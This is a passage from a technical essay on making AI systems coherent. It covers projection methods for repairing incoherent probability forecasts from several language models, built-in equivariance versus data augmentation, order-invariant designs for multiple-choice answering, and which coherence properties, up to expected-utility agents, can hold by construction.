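coherent components always give a coherent whole ⇔ G = L.

Local coherence is sufficient only if no constraint ties the components together. If one component forecasts rain and another forecasts a chess match, any two probabilities fit a joint distribution in which the events are independent, so G = L. In the flotation example, L contains every list of four numbers between 0 and 1, but G contains only those that sum to 1.

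For the other direction, suppose a list belongs to L but not to G, and each component gives its part of that list. Every component is then coherent even though the whole is incoherent. This shows that failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

A system could avoid the problem by having every component answer every question coherently and then averaging the components' answers, since an average of coherent lists of answers is also coherent. With four components, this takes four times as many answers.

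### Repairing the whole list

Correcting answers one rule at a time can make them coherent but may not produce the coherent list nearest to the original answers. Suppose a system gives rain a probability of 0.4, wind 0.5, and both together 0.7. Both together can't be more probable than rain alone, so the repair first moves those two numbers to their midpoint, 0.55. Both together is still more probable than wind, so the repair then moves that pair to 0.525. The result is coherent, with rain at 0.55 and the other two at 0.525, but the nearest coherent list gives all three a probability of 0.533.

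Kotawala uses James Boyle and Richard Dykstra's alternating method, which finds the nearest list. Before correcting the numbers for a rule again, the method undoes its last correction for that rule. In the second round, it therefore returns rain to 0.4 and raises the combination from 0.525 to 0.675, then moves both to their new midpoint, 0.5375. Repeating this for each rule brings all three numbers towards 0.533. In a system with several components, the method alternates in the same way between each component's own rules and the rules that connect the components.

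The method reaches the exact answer only in the limit, so in practice it stops when the remaining error is negligible. The alternation is unnecessary when the options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. In that case, the repair subtracts the same amount from each option's probability, and if that would make one negative, it sets that probability to 0 and takes the rest from the others.

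### Results on 1,876 question sets

Kotawala tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's answers to each question and made the averages coherent within each question set. He then took the answer to each question from one of the four models, chosen at random. Any remaining incoherence therefore came from combining answers from different models.

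The table shows how often the combined answers were incoherent and how repairing them changed the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Relation between the questions | Question sets | Incoherent | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 536 | 66% | −0.0137 |
| Two events and "both" | 536 | 33% | −0.0076 |
| Two events and "either" | 536 | 43% | +0.0027 |
| Options of which exactly one is right | 268 | 94% | −0.0048 |

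The "either" questions got slightly worse. Projection lowers the squared error in every set whose recorded outcomes obey the declared relation, so the outcomes in some sets must have violated it. Kotawala attributes the increase in error to mistakes in resolving a few questions. The paper also reports an overall improvement of 0.018, which can't be the average of the four changes because it is larger than any of them.

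Differences between the models explain only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala combined answers from four separate runs of Claude Haiku, the average distance from coherence was still 22 to 60 per cent of what it had been with four different models, depending on the relation.

Kotawala also calculated how much repair would help someone betting on the forecasts. The bettor divides a fixed stake among the options in proportion to the system's probabilities, and the score is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the winner. Over 1,770 bets, repair raised this score by an average of 0.115 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to a payoff about 12 per cent higher. This average counts the gain as zero for the 518 bets that had no single winner. On the other 1,252, the average gain was 0.168 nats, or about 18 per cent.

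For bettors whose staking rule already corrects for incoherence, the gain on those 1,252 bets fell to 0.006 nats, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Repair is therefore valuable mainly when the person or program using the probabilities does not already correct for incoherence. The gain was concentrated in the most incoherent quarter of the bets, and there was none in the more coherent half.

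The accuracy theorem doesn't guarantee a higher payoff, because it is about squared error. In the flotation example, a bettor using the original answers would put 15.6 per cent of the stake on the first option, while one using the repaired answers would put only 1.5 per cent on it. If that option won, repair would have cut the payoff by about 90 per cent.

### Asking language models to fix the problem

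Kotawala also tried three remedies that rely on the language models themselves: giving each model web search results about its question, telling each model what all the options were, and having an additional language model combine the answers. All the questions had several options, exactly one of which was right.

| Remedy | Question sets | Mean distance before | Mean distance after | Sets made worse |
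|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 20 |
| Listing all the options | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 5 |
| A language model combines the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 7 |
| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0 (to rounding) | 0 |

Search made the incoherence worse because models asked about different options could find the same evidence and each treat it as support for its own option. On a question about which range the world's population would fall into in mid-2027, several models found similar United Nations estimates. Each gave its own range a probability of about 0.7, and the sum of the probabilities rose to 2.22.

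The other two remedies reduced the average distance considerably but didn't guarantee coherence. In a separate test, telling the models that the probabilities must sum to 1 added no significant improvement over listing the options. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, which receives the relation as an exact equation, while the language models have to infer it from text.

Another arrangement let a planning model query the other models repeatedly and then submit all the final probabilities together. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, none of the 200 final lists was incoherent, but the system made nearly seven times as many model calls. This coherence is still learned, because nothing prevents the planner from submitting an incoherent list.

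With stronger models, the contradictions were smaller but no less frequent. Kotawala repeated the main experiment on the sets with exactly one right option, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The combined answers were incoherent in 97.8 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for the weaker models, while the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning, and developers have since released stronger models. But better models don't remove the cause, because each one still answers without access to the others' answers.

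### Which answer should change?

Projection adjusts the answers without considering the reasons behind them. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1 per cent and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5 per cent. The second probability cannot coherently exceed the first, because the larger win implies the smaller one, so projection moves both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct, although the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

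They instead trained a small language model to decide how to revise the forecasts. For each of 1,587 test questions, another model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or a larger winning margin. GPT-5.1 with web search forecast each question separately and explained its reasoning. The trained model then read the forecasts and explanations together and revised the probabilities.

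This lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 9.3 per cent and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent. Projection removed all the inconsistency but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. A language model without the special training also made the forecasts fully consistent when asked to repair them, but this worsened the Brier score by 4.0 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the explanations from the trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.7 per cent, about the same as projection's.

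Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which forecast has better support. More forecasts probably help too, since averaging ten forecasts of the same question lowered the Brier score by 6.6 per cent. A designer could also project the trained model's answers. That would remove the remaining inconsistency without increasing the total squared error over all the related questions, although the error on the original question could rise.

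### Only the relations on the list

Projection guarantees coherence exactly, but only for the questions and relations someone has declared. It does not enforce undeclared relations, and can even break one that held before. Suppose the system also gives heavy rain a probability of 0.68, which is coherent with 0.7 for rain. If the designer has declared only that the probabilities of rain and no rain sum to 1, projection lowers rain to 0.65 and leaves heavy rain at 0.68. The repaired forecasts are more accurate overall, but they now give heavy rain a higher probability than rain.

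In some systems, the relations are easy to obtain. Kotawala notes that when components exchange answers in a fixed format, the format can specify that four fields are the options for one question. When they exchange ordinary text, some method must first identify which statements are related, and Kotawala leaves this problem open.

Yuan and colleagues used one language model to write the related questions and another to check the relations between them. They reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no errors. This is good evidence that the relations are usually right, but relying on language models makes the guarantee of coherence depend on a learned step. The method also covers only opposites, sets of exclusive options and events that imply one another.

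Even when every relation is declared, exact repair can take too much computation. As with an explicit probabilistic model, the number of joint outcomes can double with each yes/no event. Some relations keep the number small. For example, if exactly one of 30 options is right, there are only 30 possible outcomes. But as with exact inference, no efficient method can work for every set of logically related events unless P = NP.

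Repairing small groups of related events in turn takes less computation. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* proves that this improves the total Brier score whatever happens, but the result is coherent only within each group. Suppose three towns each elect a mayor from one of two parties, and a system gives each pair of towns a probability of 0.9 of choosing different parties. Any two of these forecasts are coherent together, but all three are not, because at most two of the pairs can differ. The three probabilities therefore can't sum to more than 2, and these sum to 2.7. Repairing two forecasts at a time would leave them unchanged.

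The best repair also depends on which questions the designer has asked the model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, study how to fit a joint distribution to a model's predictions of each variable from all the others. Five yes/no variables give 80 such predictions, and 30 variables give more than 16 billion. Any prediction the designer hasn't collected could change which distribution fits best. In tests on a model for tabular data, they found that fitting its predictions in one direction, such as A given B, didn't necessarily improve the fit for B given A.

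### New questions reopen old answers

A coherent list of forecasts may have to change when someone asks a new question. Suppose the system has repaired its forecasts to 0.65 for rain and 0.35 for no rain, and is then asked about heavy rain. The model answers 0.75, which is higher than its forecast for rain. The nearest coherent list for all three is 0.683 for rain, 0.317 for no rain and 0.683 for heavy rain, so both earlier forecasts have to change. As with the late train and the strikes, a bettor can profit from the change, and anyone who acted on the old forecast can't undo that decision.

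The system could instead keep its earlier answers fixed and change only the new one. This is always possible if the earlier answers are coherent, because a coherent list of probabilities can be extended to any further event. Here it would lower heavy rain to 0.65. But the accuracy guarantee no longer applies, because this repair treats the old forecasts as certainly right. If the true probabilities are 0.8 for rain and 0.75 for heavy rain, the model's new answer was exactly right, and the repair changes it to fit an incorrect earlier forecast. This raises the total squared error from 0.045 to 0.055, whereas repairing all three forecasts together would have reduced it to 0.032.

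## Is it better to build a constraint in or to let the model learn it?

In the Warcraft experiment described earlier, a layer that excluded invalid paths did much better than a training penalty on them. Researchers have compared the two approaches at larger scale, using other constraints that, like coherence, relate a network's answers to different inputs. Most of this work concerns rotated objects and reordered options.

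### Turning the input turns the output

Suppose a network predicts where a ball will be in one second. If the ball is rolling north at 10 metres per second, the answer is 10 metres further north. If we turn the whole scene a quarter-turn clockwise, the answer should turn too, to 10 metres further east. A network f is equivariant under rotation if this always happens:

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every rotation g.

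Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as it should when a network classifies an object.

A designer can build in equivariance by restricting which calculations the network can do. To predict how a ball moves, for example, the network could take the arrows from that ball to all the others, multiply each arrow by a number that depends only on the arrows' lengths, and add up the results. Rotating the scene rotates the arrows but doesn't change their lengths, so the prediction rotates with the scene whatever the weights are. The alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples. This makes equivariance likely but doesn't guarantee it.

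Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on 400,000 simulated scenes of 3 to 10 colliding rigid objects. One network was a standard transformer, and the other had built-in equivariance under rotations, reflections and shifts. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

With practically unlimited data, the researchers trained both kinds at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The lowest loss (mean squared error) for a budget of C operations was roughly

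1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

Across this range, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's. According to the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. The formulas also predict that it would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to support this prediction because their 95 per cent confidence intervals largely overlap.

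The practical advantage may be smaller than a factor of 13. Two models with the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. The equivariant transformer's lead grew as data became scarcer. But the standard transformer did just as well when it went through a small dataset thousands of times, with new rotations each time. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, rotating it made no difference, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

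Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that equivariance matters more at larger scale for networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares built-in equivariance with training on rotated copies of the data, using one architecture to predict properties of small molecules. The equivariant version improved faster as data increased, but the version trained on rotated copies was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. That contradicts the common view that built-in symmetry helps most with little data.

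Some symmetries are also much easier to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on altered copies of three-dimensional shapes. It quickly learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size, even when these were larger than any in training. It needed many more copies to handle stretching and shearing, which change angles, and its accuracy on them was still lower.

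They attribute the result for rotations to the attention step, which compares points by multiplying their coordinates. Rotation leaves the simplest of these products unchanged, so the network only has to learn to rely on them. If this explanation generalises, a network will learn a probability rule easily only when its architecture can already represent that rule simply.

### Why AlphaFold 3 dropped its built-in symmetry

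*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, calculated atomic positions with a transformer that was equivariant under rotations and shifts. Its successor, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step, using a network without built-in equivariance. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, AlphaFold 3 randomly rotates and shifts that network's input, both in training and in use.

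The main argument for letting the model learn the constraint is that it saves time. The essayist chaitjo, in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, writes that the best equivariant networks for molecules are orders of magnitude slower to train than standard transformers on current hardware. AlphaFold 3's design is simpler and extends naturally from proteins to other biological molecules. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the scarcest resource in industry is often people's time to develop and debug a model.

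Dropping the symmetry created a problem in training. AlphaFold 3's training rotates the predicted structure to line up with the true one before measuring the error. The Boltz-1 researchers point out that a network could then reach almost zero loss by always returning the right shape in one fixed orientation, whatever the orientation of its input, and still fail to generate realistic structures.

AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can work without built-in equivariance, but its designers also changed other parts of the system, so we can't conclude that removing equivariance improved the predictions. Small violations of equivariance also do little harm here, since a biologist can use a protein structure in any orientation.

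### When the order of the options changes the answer

A language model is inconsistent if reordering the options changes which one it prefers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models compared 1,120 pairs of answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, between 25 and 76 per cent of the verdicts did not reverse to match the new order.

Transformers get information about order from each token's position number and, in most language models, from a rule that each token can use only the tokens before it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both. Every answer option starts at the same position, right after the question, and no option's tokens can use another option's tokens. Reordering the options therefore doesn't change the calculations for any of them, and the final answer depends on a sum over all the options, which is the same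 in any order. Rounding errors do vary slightly with the order of addition, so the researchers needed 32-bit arithmetic for the answer to stay the same in practice.

They fine-tuned five language models with and without these changes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the ordinary version of Gemma 2B had an average accuracy of 56.3 per cent, but it answered 26.9 per cent of the questions correctly in every order of the answer choices. The order-invariant version scored 65.0 per cent on both measures. Across the five models and four tests, the order-invariant version had the higher average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons.

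*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar design, tree attention, with shuffling the options during training. It used one small model, about 891,000 training examples and seven tests. The table's third column counts a question only if the model answered it correctly in every order tried. The times are for questions with about ten options.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct in every order | Median time |
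|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9% | 57.5% | 35.5 ms |
| Shuffling, two passes through the data | 68.6% | 58.8% | 35.5 ms |
| Shuffling, four passes | 67.7% | 58.2% | 35.5 ms |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% | 81.3 ms |
| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.2 ms |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 66.8% | 38.7 ms |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 67.9% | 38.7 ms |

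Tree attention removed the order effect without lowering average accuracy. It made each training step about 20 per cent slower, whereas shuffling doubled the amount of training with two passes and quadrupled it with four. Tree attention also raised the median response time on long texts from 413 to 598 milliseconds.

A guarantee can reduce accuracy if the design removes useful information. In the fifth row, reading each option without the question also made order irrelevant, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points. The model did especially badly on questions such as "which of these is not…", where its accuracy was 44.4 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for ordinary training.

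The table somewhat understates the effect of shuffling, because repeating the same examples makes a model more sensitive to order. After four passes, the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order was 14.2 points with a fixed order and 9.5 points with shuffling, a reduction of about a third.

In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) found a similar pattern in Laya, a model with 421 million weights. They fine-tuned it in three ways on the same 2,818 examples and tested each version on 951 questions. Reordering the options changed the answer to 11.4 per cent of the questions after training without shuffling, 7.2 per cent after training with shuffling, and 0.5 per cent with an order-blind layout. Average accuracy was 86 to 87 per cent for all three versions. Over several training runs, shuffling reduced the average share of changed answers by about a quarter, from 11.3 to 8.5 per cent.

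Another test gave the models twelve options with identical descriptions that differed only in position and name. The model trained with shuffling gave the most likely position 2.2 times the probability of the least likely one. With the order-blind layout, the ratio was 1.2. Shuffling had taught the model to rely on an option's content when the content was informative, but had not removed its bias toward certain positions.

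Training for stability can also reduce accuracy. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on eight shuffled copies of each example. Consistency rose by 2 to 6 points, but accuracy fell by 1 to 8. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with extra reward for questions that the model gets right in many orders. It improved both consistency and accuracy, so the accuracy loss came from the fine-tuning method and is avoidable.

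Adding an order-invariant design to a finished model has a similar problem, because the model learned to work without it. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) found that adding such a design lowered average accuracy in models that handle images and text. They recovered accuracy by training each modified model to match the original's answer probabilities, which beat ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers by 2.0 to 4.2 points.

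As with pairs of responses, a designer can also leave the network unchanged and average its answers over every order of the options. But the number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four options to more than 3.6 million for ten. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, Adly reports that a network with augmented training and this kind of averaging exactly matched an equivariant one on a small artificial task. The averaging is itself a built-in constraint, applied when the network runs.

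### Forecasts that must add up

Suppose a company forecasts sales for three regions and for the whole country. The forecasts agree by construction if the network outputs only the regional figures r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the system computes the national one as

total = r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

Computing the national forecast as the sum of three regional forecasts can make it less accurate. If each regional forecast has a typical error of 10 units and the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is √(10² + 10² + 10²), or about 17. A separate national forecast might have a typical error of only 12, but the additive design cannot use it. If its error is independent of the regional ones, combining the two national estimates in the best proportions reduces the typical error to about 10. A projection that gives more weight to the more reliable forecasts combines them this way and adjusts the regional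 figures to match the new total.

Brehmer and colleagues imposed a similar constraint on their forecasts of moving objects. The points on a rigid object must stay the same distance apart, so the network doesn't predict each point separately. It predicts a rotation and a shift for each small surface of the object and averages them to get a single rotation R and a single shift t. Every point v then moves to

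R·v + t.

Applying the same shift and rotation to every point preserves the distance between any two of them, because the shift cancels out and a rotation preserves lengths. In preliminary experiments, predicting this motion gave substantially better forecasts than predicting the points directly. The researchers used this method in both transformers, so even the one that had to learn rotational symmetry had rigidity built in.

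### True, nearly true and false constraints

Rigidity helps because it holds exactly in the simulation. A constraint that is only nearly true limits how accurate a network can become. For example, suppose 2 per cent of a company's sales are online orders that belong to no region. A network that calculates national sales by adding the regions can never get every figure right, however much data it has. The constraint may still help when there are few examples, because the network's other errors are then much larger than 2 per cent, but an unconstrained network can become more accurate with more data.

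*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a program that learns to draw samples from difficult probability distributions. Building in equivariance to changes of scale helped the program with unfamiliar distributions but made it somewhat worse on the family used in training. The researchers suggest that the scale of the training distributions contained useful information that the equivariant version could not use.

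A false constraint can be worse than none. Adly gave a network a symmetry that the task didn't have, and it did worse than an unconstrained one with the same amount of computation. A designer can make this mistake by choosing a formula that enforces more than intended. Suppose a route planner stores a point for each place and estimates travel time as the straight-line distance between two points. The estimates obey the triangle inequality, so going directly from A to C never takes longer than going through B. But the estimates are also the same in both directions, which is wrong for a cyclist on a hill.

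The planner can keep the first property without the second by storing several numbers hᵢ for each place and using

time(A, C) = the largest of 0 and all the differences hᵢ(C) − hᵢ(A).

Each difference between A and C is the sum of the differences from A to B and from B to C, so the triangle inequality still holds, but going from A to C can now take a different amount of time than going from C to A.

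Even order invariance doesn't hold for some questions. If one option is "both of the above", reordering the list changes that option's meaning. Similarly, a single reward score can't represent a group's cyclic preferences.

A constraint can make training harder even when it is true. For example, the layer that kept "animal" at least as probable as "cat" needed a different loss.

### Does scale make built-in constraints unnecessary?

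According to Pres and colleagues, machine learning designers used to shape a network's behaviour through its architecture, but now they generally specify behaviour through data and choose architectures mainly for scale and efficiency. This has produced abilities that nobody knew how to build in, and AlphaFold 3 fits the pattern. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that model size, the amount of data and the training method can affect learned equivariance more than architecture does. On this view, designers would often do better to use a larger model or more data than to work on building in a constraint.

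The same paper found that the learned symmetry was weaker on new data than on the training data in every class of model. Larger models are also still sensitive to the order of options. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models. On two of the tests, the largest open model, with 27 billion weights, lost only about 3 points less accuracy when the options were reordered than a model with 2.2 billion weights did. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8 per cent of its average accuracy in every order tried with 4 options, but only 44.2 per cent with 151.

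High average accuracy can hide these failures. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that accuracy and sensitivity to order often didn't change together across models and ways of asking.

Rare failures also accumulate when a system makes many decisions. When Khan and L's shuffled model was confident, reordering changed 0.7 per cent of its answers. If each decision carried that risk independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred decisions depended on the order would be about 50 per cent.

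A seller who controls the list that a shopping assistant reads could try different orders until the assistant picks the seller's product. An order-invariant design prevents this, but the seller could still try different names for the product. In Khan and L's test, where the options had identical descriptions, the order-invariant model still preferred some option names to others.

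## Which coherence properties could an advanced system have by construction?

A designer can build some coherence properties into a system with a single line of arithmetic. Others require the system to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing, which no known architecture guarantees for ordinary language. The table lists nine properties, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Property | Mechanism | What the guarantee covers | What the system still has to learn |
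|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (probabilities sum to 1) | Softmax over the options | One answer to one prompt | Which options are likely |
| Antisymmetry | Difference between two scores, or a skew-symmetric product | Any two responses to the same prompt | Which response is better |
| Transitivity | One fixed score per option | Options scored under the same prompt | The scores |
| Complementary answers to a statement and its negation | Logistic function of the difference between their scores | Pairs the system recognises | Recognising the pairs, and the scores |
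| Additivity over a listed partition | One softmax over the parts, with sums for everything else | Events built from that list | The probabilities, and whether the list is complete |
| Bayesian updating | Conditional probabilities from a stored joint distribution | Evidence that the model can express and gives a probability above zero | The distribution, and how to read the evidence |
| Expected-utility choice | Explicit calculation and maximisation | Formal options the agent evaluates exactly | The world model, the utilities, and what each option means |
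| Equal answers to reworded questions | Converting each question to a standard form before answering | Wordings that convert to the same form | The conversion |
| Full logical consistency | A solver or constraint layer for finite lists of variables, nothing for statements in general | The declared variables and rules | The variables, the rules, and how sentences map onto them |

The first three properties hold whatever the options mean, because they follow from the formula that combines the scores. For the same reason, their scope is narrow. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that next-word probabilities form a distribution for each fixed context, and that a related question is a different context. For the properties from the fourth row on, the system has to work out how questions are related before a formula can help.

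### A statement and its negation

Suppose a network can score any statement, and let s(A) be the score of statement A. The system can then compute the probability of A as

p(A) = σ(s(A) − s(not A)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If "the bridge will open in May" scores 1.2 and "the bridge will not open in May" scores 0.4, their probabilities are σ(0.8) = 0.69 and σ(−0.8) = 0.31. They sum to 1 for any setting of the weights, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every number z. Each answer takes two runs of the network instead of one.

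The rule works only if the system recognises that two statements are opposites. Someone might ask whether the bridge will stay closed throughout May, which is the opposite of opening in May. If the system misses this, it compares "the bridge will stay closed throughout May" with "the bridge will not stay closed throughout May". If these score 0.9 and 0.5, the system gives a probability of 0.60, and its probabilities for the bridge opening and staying closed sum to 1.29.

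Pairing the wrong statements can be worse. "Every train was late" and "every train was not late" look like opposites, but the second can mean that no train was late. Suppose there are two trains, with a probability of 0.3 that both were late, 0.2 that neither was, and 0.5 that exactly one was. On that reading, the correct probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5. The rule forces the sum up to 1, so at least one answer must be too high by at least 0.25.

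Language models also often mishandle negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer after a question was negated in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They explain that the models suppress the original answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude, so it can return when the suppression is too weak.

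The negation rule would make such a model coherent but would not make it informative. If the network barely distinguishes a statement from its negation and scores them 1.2 and 1.1, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. Training with this formula should help, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and pushes them apart.

Making a model larger doesn't reliably substitute for the rule. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often failed tests of negation and that, for two other kinds of logical relation, consistency often fell as models got larger.

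### From pairs to partitions

Ensuring that the probabilities of each statement and its negation sum to 1 doesn't make the probabilities of three exclusive options sum to 1. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, and each option's score minus its negation's score is 0.8, −0.8 and −0.4, respectively. The rule then gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.31 and 0.40, which sum to 1.40. The formula handles each option and its negation separately from the other pairs, so the total could be anything between 0 and 3.

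A single softmax over the three options gives probabilities that sum to 1. For example, scores of 1.2 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for dry weather give probabilities of 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27. The system then adds these to get the probability of any event built from the three options, such as 0.45 for no rain, without running the network again. Negation and additivity therefore hold for all such events.

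As with projection, an incomplete list of options makes the answers wrong. Leaving out dry weather would raise the probability of rain to 0.75. Li and colleagues report that Jev's developer describes a choice question as relative to its options and a yes/no question as absolute. A design that forced the two answers to match would therefore introduce an error whenever a user forgot an option.

Two complete lists can also contradict each other. One softmax might give snow a probability of 0.18 while another, over temperature bands, gives only 0.05 to temperatures low enough for snow. To rule this out, the system needs a joint distribution over both lists, which requires the computation described earlier.

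### Updating on evidence

A system that stores a joint distribution can also update coherently by construction, because it calculates every conditional probability from that distribution. The order in which evidence arrives then doesn't affect the resulting probabilities.

The system still has to turn what it reads into events in its model. In the storm example, one late train raises the probability of a storm from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose two passengers complain about the same train and the system records two late trains. If the model treats delays as independent once the weather is known, a correct Bayesian update raises the probability of a storm to 0.9, even though only one train was late.

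### An agent that maximises expected utility

An agent can combine its beliefs and preferences coherently by construction if it has three parts. A world model stores P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. A utility function u(o) gives each outcome a number. A maximisation step calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

for every available action, where the sum runs over all outcomes, and picks the action with the highest result.

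For example, suppose an agent is booking travel to a meeting. The train arrives on time with probability 0.8, and the utility is 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A taxi arrives on time with probability 0.95, but it costs more, so its utilities are 8 and −2. The expected utilities are 8.0 for the train and 7.5 for the taxi, so the agent books the train.

The agent's formal options are the outcomes in its model and all gambles over them. With a finite number of outcomes and exact arithmetic, its preferences over these options satisfy four axioms:

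- Completeness and transitivity hold because every option has a single number.
- Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their order unchanged. If a coin flip might cancel the meeting, with a utility of 5, the averages become 6.5 for the train and 6.25 for the taxi, so the train still comes first.
- Continuity requires that an option ranked between two others be exactly as good as some gamble between them. Here, a 75 per cent chance of arriving on time by train, and otherwise arriving late, has the same expected utility as the taxi.

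John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the converse in the 1940s: any preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by expected utilities. The explicit agent therefore has independence in addition to the transitivity that a single reward score provides.

### Where the agent's guarantee ends

Real agents usually have too many possible plans to evaluate them all. Suppose an agent examines a fresh random sample of plans each time it chooses. It may pick plan B on Monday because its search missed plan A, and pick A over B on Tuesday. Its choices then don't fit a single ranking, even though its stored utilities haven't changed.

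Estimating expected utilities by simulation causes a similar problem. If the agent runs a new simulation for every comparison, random errors can produce a preference cycle. Storing one estimate per option and reusing it restores transitivity, even if the estimates are wrong. To satisfy independence, the agent also has to calculate the values of gambles from the stored estimates. A coin flip between the train and the taxi should be worth 7.75. If the agent simulates the coin flip separately and gets 8.3, it prefers the gamble to both of its possible results, which violates independence.

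The guarantee also ends when developers replace the model. Suppose Monday's version assigns the train a utility of 8.0 and the taxi 7.5, and pays a small fee to exchange a taxi booking for a train ticket. On Tuesday, with no new evidence, an updated version assigns the train 7.0 and the taxi 7.5, and pays another fee to change back. Each version is coherent, but together they have paid two fees to return to the original booking. A new model may also have different variables. If the old utility function counts meetings attended and the new model distinguishes attending in person from joining by video, someone has to decide the value of each.

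Descriptions in ordinary language can create a money pump even if the model never changes. Suppose the agent treats "take the train" and "go by rail" as different options, although both describe the same ticket. It values "take the train" at 8.0, the taxi at 7.5, and "go by rail" at 7.2. A seller can offer to exchange a "rail" booking for the taxi, and then the taxi for the "train". The agent pays a fee for each exchange and ends up with the ticket it started with, even though its preferences over the formal options satisfy all four axioms throughout.

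### Turning sentences into formal variables

A system could treat "train" and "rail" alike by construction if it converted every question into a standard form and computed the answer from that form alone. Two wordings that convert to the same form would then always get the same answer. A simpler approach is to generate several rewordings of each question and average the answers, but this guarantees agreement only if every wording leads to the same set of rewordings. If one wording leads to A, B and C, and another to B, C and D, the averages can differ.

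A language model usually does the conversion, so the reliability of this step is learned. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested a simplified version of it. They started with a graph that specified which pairs of statements were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated, wrote simple statements to match it, and asked nine language models to reconstruct the graph from the text. For example, "the living room is hot" is inconsistent with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", but unrelated to "the kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot".

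The 76 graphs had 5 to 23 statements each. The researchers scored each reconstruction with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result. When about a fifth of the pairs were related, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 and the open-weight model QwQ-32B averaged 0.92. When about three-quarters were related, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.62. Some models also rarely added statements that weren't in the text.

Their design then divides the statements into an accepted and a rejected group, splitting as many inconsistent pairs as possible between the two while keeping consistent pairs together. This is a version of MAX-CUT, a hard optimisation problem, but a computer can solve it exactly for graphs this small. The solution is optimal for the given graph, but the graph itself may be wrong. A graph of 23 statements has 253 pairs, so even if a model labelled each pair correctly with an independent probability of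 0.99, the whole graph would be right only about 8 per cent of the time.

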